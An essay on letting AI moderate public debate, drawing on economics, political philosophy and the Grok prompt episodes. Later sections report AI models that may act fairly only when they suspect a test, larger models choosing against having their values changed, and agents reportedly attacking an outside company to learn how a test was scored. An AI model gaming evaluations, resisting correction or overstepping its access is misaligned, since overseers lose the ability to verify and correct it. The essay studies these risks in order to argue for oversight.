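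There is good evidence that AI makes writing more uniform, and some evidence that it does the same to ideas. Most of the studies are short, and many used models that are now old, so they can't show what ten years of asking the same few systems would do to a country's opinions. Some uniformity is also useful because, as Sourati and colleagues accept, people who differ too much struggle to understand each other or work together.

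### What defenders can answer

Competition between AI companies offers only partial protection. Defenders can point out that nobody is proposing a single AI for the whole world, and rival models do disagree, as Grok and Perplexity often did. People who consult chatbots can tell from a disagreement that at least one answer is wrong or incomplete. But the models' mistakes may not be independent. Companies train them on much of the same text, and more capable models had more similar values in Mazeika's study. Competition also helps less once a network has chosen its moderator, because a rival model can't restore a post that the moderator removes.

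Another reply is that people can question an AI's answers, which they could never do with a television newsreader. Williams stresses this, and it partly meets what Mill wanted, since the model has to answer each objection. But these conversations are private, so if one reader finds a serious flaw in the AI's reasoning, the next won't hear about it unless the company collects such objections and acts on them. An AI can also win an argument when it is wrong. In a note to his Asia Times essay, Smith cites a study in which models persuaded people by overwhelming them with information, much of it wrong, and often left them with less accurate beliefs.

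The best reply is that the open debate Mill described doesn't exist. A few companies' ranking systems already decide what most people see. Smith cites an experiment which found that Twitter's system showed users more angry posts attacking the other political side than a chronological feed would have, and that these posts made users feel worse about their opponents. An AI judge that prioritized accuracy could easily improve on that. It is unfair to compare such a judge with an ideal seminar in which everybody listens and the best argument wins.

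If a few systems already have too much influence, letting one of them decide what is true would make the problem worse. It could also shut out writers like Smith, who made his name in 2011 as an angry graduate student mocking senior economists for dismissing government stimulus. Established bloggers promoted him because they enjoyed the mockery. He thinks he would have had no chance in 1971, when newspapers and broadcasters decided who was heard. An AI that ranked posts by courtesy and closeness to expert opinion might also have hidden his, without readers knowing.

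## Why a good ruler must still be answerable

If an AI hid writers like Smith, someone would have to notice and correct it. Many proposals for such systems describe what a good moderator should do, but not what would happen if the AI did something else. Economists noticed the same omission in their own advice more than a century ago.

### Advice for a benevolent despot

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell complained that books on public finance left him with an impression of "some sort of philosophy of enlightened and benevolent despotism" (quoted in Bergstrom 1993, *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*). He pictured a ruler who ranks the public's wants by importance, pays for the top ones out of taxes, and worries little about whether taxpayers think they are getting their money's worth. Bergstrom adds that a single ranking of outcomes for a whole society would suit a benevolent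 monarchy, but not a society in which many people's preferences count. An AI moderator's scoring formula is such a single ranking.

Wicksell wanted parliaments to vote on each expense together with the taxes that would pay for it, and to require near-unanimity. Suppose a bridge costs 100 crowns and is worth 80 to a miller and 40 to a farmer. The farmer would reject an equal split, but both would agree if the miller paid 65 and the farmer 35. If the bridge were worth only 50 to the miller, no split would satisfy both, and Wicksell would conclude it wasn't worth building. Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, notes that Swedish farmers had once held a veto over new taxes. She also lists the abuses Wicksell feared, including obstruction by a minority with a veto. Community Notes has the same strength and weakness, as the Los Angeles case showed.

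The American economist James Buchanan took up Wicksell's complaint in his 1986 Nobel lecture. According to an introduction published by the Mercatus Center, he told economists to stop giving advice as if a benevolent despot employed them, and to study the rules under which politicians make decisions. He thought people pursue their own interests in politics as they do in markets, and that the two differ mainly in their rules. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2003) quotes him as saying that Wicksell's warning was one reason he had always been an outsider in his profession.

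The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* mentions a lesson from this line of research: a government trying to correct a market failure may create an equally serious failure of its own. Similarly, the failings of Community Notes' raters are a reason to consider replacing them with AI, but they should be compared with the AI that X would actually run, not an ideal one. Even if the model had no interests of its own, its owner certainly does.

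### The record of human autocrats

Research reviewed in *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) found no reliable difference in average growth between autocracies and democracies, but much more variation among autocracies. People often conclude from the very fast growth of China, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan under autocrats that an enlightened ruler does best when nobody can get in the way, but these findings don't support that.

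Autocracies can produce many successes without doing better on average, if their results vary more. Suppose autocracies and democracies both grow by 2% a year on average, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 5 points for autocracies and 2 for democracies. If growth rates follow a bell curve, about 16% of autocracies will grow by more than 7%, compared with 0.6% of democracies. With equal numbers of each, autocracies will make up 96% of the countries growing that fast. But another 16% of autocracies will shrink by more than 3%. In the words of the NYU Development Research Institute's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat*, "for every Lee Kuan Yew, there is a Jean-Bédel Bokassa". Lee made Singapore rich, while Bokassa crowned himself emperor of the Central African Republic. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* also reports a wider spread among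 autocracies, in data going back to 1789.

Autocracies run by one person or a small elite also seem to do worse on average. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared economic growth in 176 countries between 1961 and 2010. Democracies grew by 2.4% a year and autocracies with strong institutions, such as a ruling party, by 2.31%. Autocracies in which one person or a small elite held power grew by only 1.37%. An extra percentage point a year makes a country 64% richer after fifty years. After adjusting for other differences between countries, the paper found that autocracies grew more slowly than democracies on some measures but not on others. Where there was a gap, it came from the regimes run by one person or a small elite.

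This fits the idea that rulers need restraint from somewhere, even if it comes from their own party, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that only elections keep rulers useful. Blattman and colleagues suggest several reasons why rulers need restraint, including that frightened subordinates tell an all-powerful ruler what he wants to hear.

Jones and Olken (2004), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tried to isolate the effect of individual rulers by studying 57 who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed after autocrats died, but not detectably after democratic leaders did. In Mozambique the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who set up a one-party communist state, and grew by 2.4% a year after his death in 1986. So who rules seems to matter most where nobody can stop the ruler. But Easterly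 doubts that individuals explain much of the variation in growth, because it varied more within rulers' terms than between rulers. He thinks a more likely explanation is that democracies cope better with outside shocks, though he accepts that wars and dependence on commodity exports could also account for the pattern.

Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell which rulers were good for economic growth. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contributions of 650 leaders and could distinguish only about 45 from zero. Judging leaders by growth during their terms produced larger errors than assuming that all leaders were equally good.

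An AI moderator would be easier to assess than a national leader, because it makes thousands of decisions an hour and outsiders could check a large sample of them, while a leader has only one economy and a few years. The comparison is also limited because growth is only one part of good government, and a careful developer doesn't choose a model the way a general comes to power in a coup. But a network that installs an unchecked moderator without good evidence about its aims takes the same kind of gamble as a country with an unchecked ruler.

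### The kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people under a ruler's unchecked power are unfree, even if they can be sure the ruler is good. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose kind master leaves him alone. The slave does what he likes, but only because his master lets him. If the master's mood changed, nothing would protect the slave. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree even if his master never harms him. He calls this condition *domination*, which means being subject to someone who can interfere in your choices at will.

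A slave in this position has good reason to watch his master's moods and laugh at his jokes. Similarly, people on social networks write "unalive" instead of "kill" in case a filter flags their post. They may do this even if the filter would not have flagged it.

Pettit doesn't object to all interference. In one of his examples, you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and ask him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If you beg for it back tonight and he refuses, he interferes with you but doesn't dominate you, because you set the terms and can change them. A moderator could likewise remove many posts without dominating anyone, if users could challenge its decisions and help to change its rules. But if nobody can appeal against its decisions or replace it, its users are in the slave's position, even if the moderator is fair.

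The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that our freedom depends on how likely interference is, not on whether it is possible, since it is always possible. Your neighbours could together lock you in a cellar tonight, but you are not their slave. On this view, if good safeguards made unfair removals extremely rare, users would have little to complain about, and might be much better off than under an answerable moderator that made ten times as many mistakes.

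Pettit replies that the slave could then free himself by flattery. If he grovels well enough, his master becomes less likely to interfere, but it would be strange to call this becoming free. Pettit seems right about freedom, but Carter and Kramer could still be right about what matters most, because someone who urgently needs true reports about a flood might sensibly accept some domination in return for far fewer errors.

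But somebody has to establish that the errors are rare. You have good reason to think your neighbours won't lock you up, because there are laws against it and you can see the police enforce them. With a moderator that nobody can question, you have only its owner's assurance that it rarely errs. So the safeguards that would satisfy Carter and Kramer must be ones that outsiders can check, and Pettit wants people to be able to use them as well. The two sides disagree about what freedom is, but they would ask a social network for many of the same safeguards.

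### Who stands behind the AI

An AI moderator also has an owner, who can change what it does without retraining it. Chatbots follow a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the operator adds to every conversation and can rewrite in minutes. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

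On 14 May, Grok started talking about "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, review changes to them and monitor Grok around the clock.

In July, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. It said the faulty instructions included one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and that the underlying language model was not at fault. The same week, the Associated Press reported that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

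xAI's explanation was presumably meant to reassure people, but it should worry anyone who hopes to rely on a moderator's good character. The model had the same training throughout, and a few sentences from its operator were enough to change how it behaved.

Some of the changes that summer were deliberate. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok named low birth rates instead, according to the New York Times. In September the newspaper reported that by 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of a set of political questions, though some answers on social issues had moved to the left. Smith was therefore partly right that owners find it hard to give a model their politics, but it seems much easier to change its answers on a particular subject.

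In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think it is a mistake to treat large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to markets, bureaucracies and print, which also help people use information that others have gathered. Like a price, a language model summarises what many people have contributed and leaves a lot out. When you ask a chatbot to help with a job application, you are indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

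On this view, asking whether a model is benevolent makes little more sense than asking whether the stock market is. We should ask instead who gains power from the model and which institutions restrain them. Farrell and colleagues point out that print eventually came with editors and libel laws, and markets with deposit insurance and financial regulators, but only because people worked hard to create these institutions.

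The claim that large models are not agents looks much weaker than it did in March 2025, because OpenAI's agents have since attacked an outside company to find out how a test was scored. But the argument about institutions doesn't depend on that claim. A human judge is an agent, and we still want to know who appoints her, who pays her and who hears appeals against her decisions.

AI companies currently provide most of these institutions themselves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes how platforms write rules in legal language, hire professional decision-makers and offer appeals. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, publishes reasoned opinions like a court. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify giving a private company so much power over public speech. Even "a perfectly benevolent AI" could therefore face a crisis of legitimacy.

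Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean public acceptance, not the right to decide. Abiri cites a study from China in which the mere appearance of legality made people see government policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate. The difference matters because a company could similarly win acceptance with tidy rules and a polished appeals page while keeping a power it has no right to.

### What an owner could achieve

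An owner with a political aim could gain a lot of influence from a persuasive AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Secret persuasion seems to work much less well than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot argued against the user's opinion without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

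This should reassure anyone worried that a chatbot will quietly change their politics while helping with an unrelated task, such as a recipe. It also suggests that openness is a limited safeguard, because people changed their minds a great deal even when the chatbot didn't hide its purpose. Whether that is bad depends on whether its arguments were sound.

We can learn less from the experiment about moderators, because a moderator doesn't need to argue with anyone. It can hide one side's posts and leave the other side's up. Small effects can also matter when a single system reaches a whole country, especially in an election as close as Brazil's 2022 run-off. However, a person's opinion about one economic policy doesn't determine their vote, and a rival campaign would be trying to move people in the other direction.

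### When a model suspects a test

A network could try to rule out favouritism by testing its moderator before switching it on. This works only if the moderator behaves the same way in tests as in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

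Suppose a moderator is fair whenever it suspects a test, but otherwise favours its owner in half of the cases that affect him. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during testing, the developer will see favouritism in only 2% of those cases. If it suspects a test only 10% of the time once it is in use, it will favour its owner in 45% of them. A moderator that made random mistakes in 2% of cases, both in testing and in use, would get the same test score.

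The Institute's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like the first of these moderators. A waiter may guess that a customer is a restaurant critic and still serve him like everyone else. But the developer can't tell from the test score which kind of moderator it has. Developers can make their tests more realistic, but a more intelligent model will probably be better at spotting the remaining differences from real use, which makes good aims harder to verify.

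### Making a moderator answerable

An appeal gives people a way to correct a mistake that has already harmed them. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts, while an AI that makes 13% fewer mistakes, as Meta says its newer systems do, wrongly removes 87. If appeals reverse half of the humans' mistakes, 50 will remain. If the AI's users have a harder time reaching a person, and appeals reverse only a quarter of its mistakes, about 65 will remain. The more accurate system would then leave more mistakes uncorrected.

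Abiri wants appeals to have short, published deadlines and to end with reasons that cite the rules. The reviewers should be impartial and have a right to see the records they need. If a copy of the same model reviews the appeals, it will probably repeat many of the original mistakes. Appeals also do little about ranking, because people rarely notice it.

Outside auditors could look for problems that no user would notice. A model may behave differently when a post looks like a test, so auditors can also examine decisions it has already made about real posts. But a random sample may miss a rare bias. If one decision in 1,000 secretly favours the owner, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one such decision. Auditors would do better to concentrate on posts about the owner. If one in 20 decisions about those posts is slanted, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at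 least one.

Auditors would still have to recognise a slanted decision, and the company would have to give them the records. Meta didn't fully comply even when the Brazilian court ordered it to explain its AI tool. An audit provides very little assurance if the company can refuse or edit it.

Published rules let people compare what a moderator does with what its owner says it should do. Abiri recommends plain-language rulebooks, with a public record of every change and advance notice of important ones. xAI started publishing Grok's prompts after the episode in May. This didn't prevent the July episode, but it let outsiders see some of what had changed. A published prompt also doesn't show what a model learned in training. Nobody could have told from the instructions given to Betley's GPT-4o that training on insecure code had led it to praise Nazis.

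If AI systems had rivals, people could leave a bad one. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, warns that the owners of a dominant model could build in biases that are very hard to detect. He recalls George Orwell's idea that tanks favour despots because they are expensive and hard to make, while rifles favour democracy. Stanley hopes that AI will be more like the rifle, with many competing models, some small enough to run on people's own computers. Similarly, a social network could let each user choose among several moderators. Users could then leave a bad moderator without leaving their friends, although no moderator could protect them from the harm done by a post that everyone else could still see.

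Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, considers rivalry between AIs far more powerful than debate moderators. He argues that if superintelligent AI arrives, people will keep their liberties only if whoever controls it allows them to, which puts everyone in the position of Pettit's slave. One remedy would be to give everybody an AI assistant and improve it in small steps. Each new version would be too weak to defeat all the existing ones together, so a developer that kept it for itself couldn't take over. Dickens gives this perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of solving the problem of a developer that refuses to share. He also warns that people could use their own AIs to do catastrophic damage if attacking is easier than defending, and he would prefer to pause development. Rivalry between moderators is much less risky, because the worst a bad one can do is ruin a debate.

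Appeals, audits and competition don't change who writes the rules. Abiri proposes that the public write the rules for systems that strongly affect speech. Anthropic already trains its models on written principles it calls a constitution. Under Abiri's proposal, a legislature, regulator or other recognised public body would adopt such a document after open debate, publish its reasons and revise the document regularly. Randomly chosen citizens could hear evidence and recommend rules, and the public body would have to adopt their recommendations or explain why not.

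Letting the public write the model's rules would do more than any other remedy to answer the question of authority, but Abiri accepts that it could become a formality. A government could also use the process to write rules that protect itself, and a majority could use it to silence an unpopular religion. Wicksell would require nearly everyone to agree, which would protect minorities but also let a small group block a rule against fake pills. Countries would probably need ordinary majorities for most rules, with courts to protect basic rights. Someone would also have to check that the model followed the public's rules and not the operator's latest instructions.

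All of this is of limited use unless somebody can switch the moderator off. If only the owner can do so, the owner is still in control, and if only the government can, a minister might do it the week before an election. A court could instead have the power to suspend a moderator for a few days, with an earlier version taking over until a full hearing.

The network must also be able to run without the moderator. If a company dismisses its human reviewers and keeps no older system running, a judge would have to choose between a biased moderator and none, and might well leave the biased one in place.

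Finally, the moderator must not resist correction. The larger models in Mazeika's study chose more strongly against having their values changed, although they were only answering questions. Training a model not to undermine human oversight, as Anthropic says it does with Claude, would protect people even if the rest of the model's training had gone wrong. People who agreed to a lasting handover would give up the power to switch the AI off, so they could not undo the decision if they had misjudged the AI.
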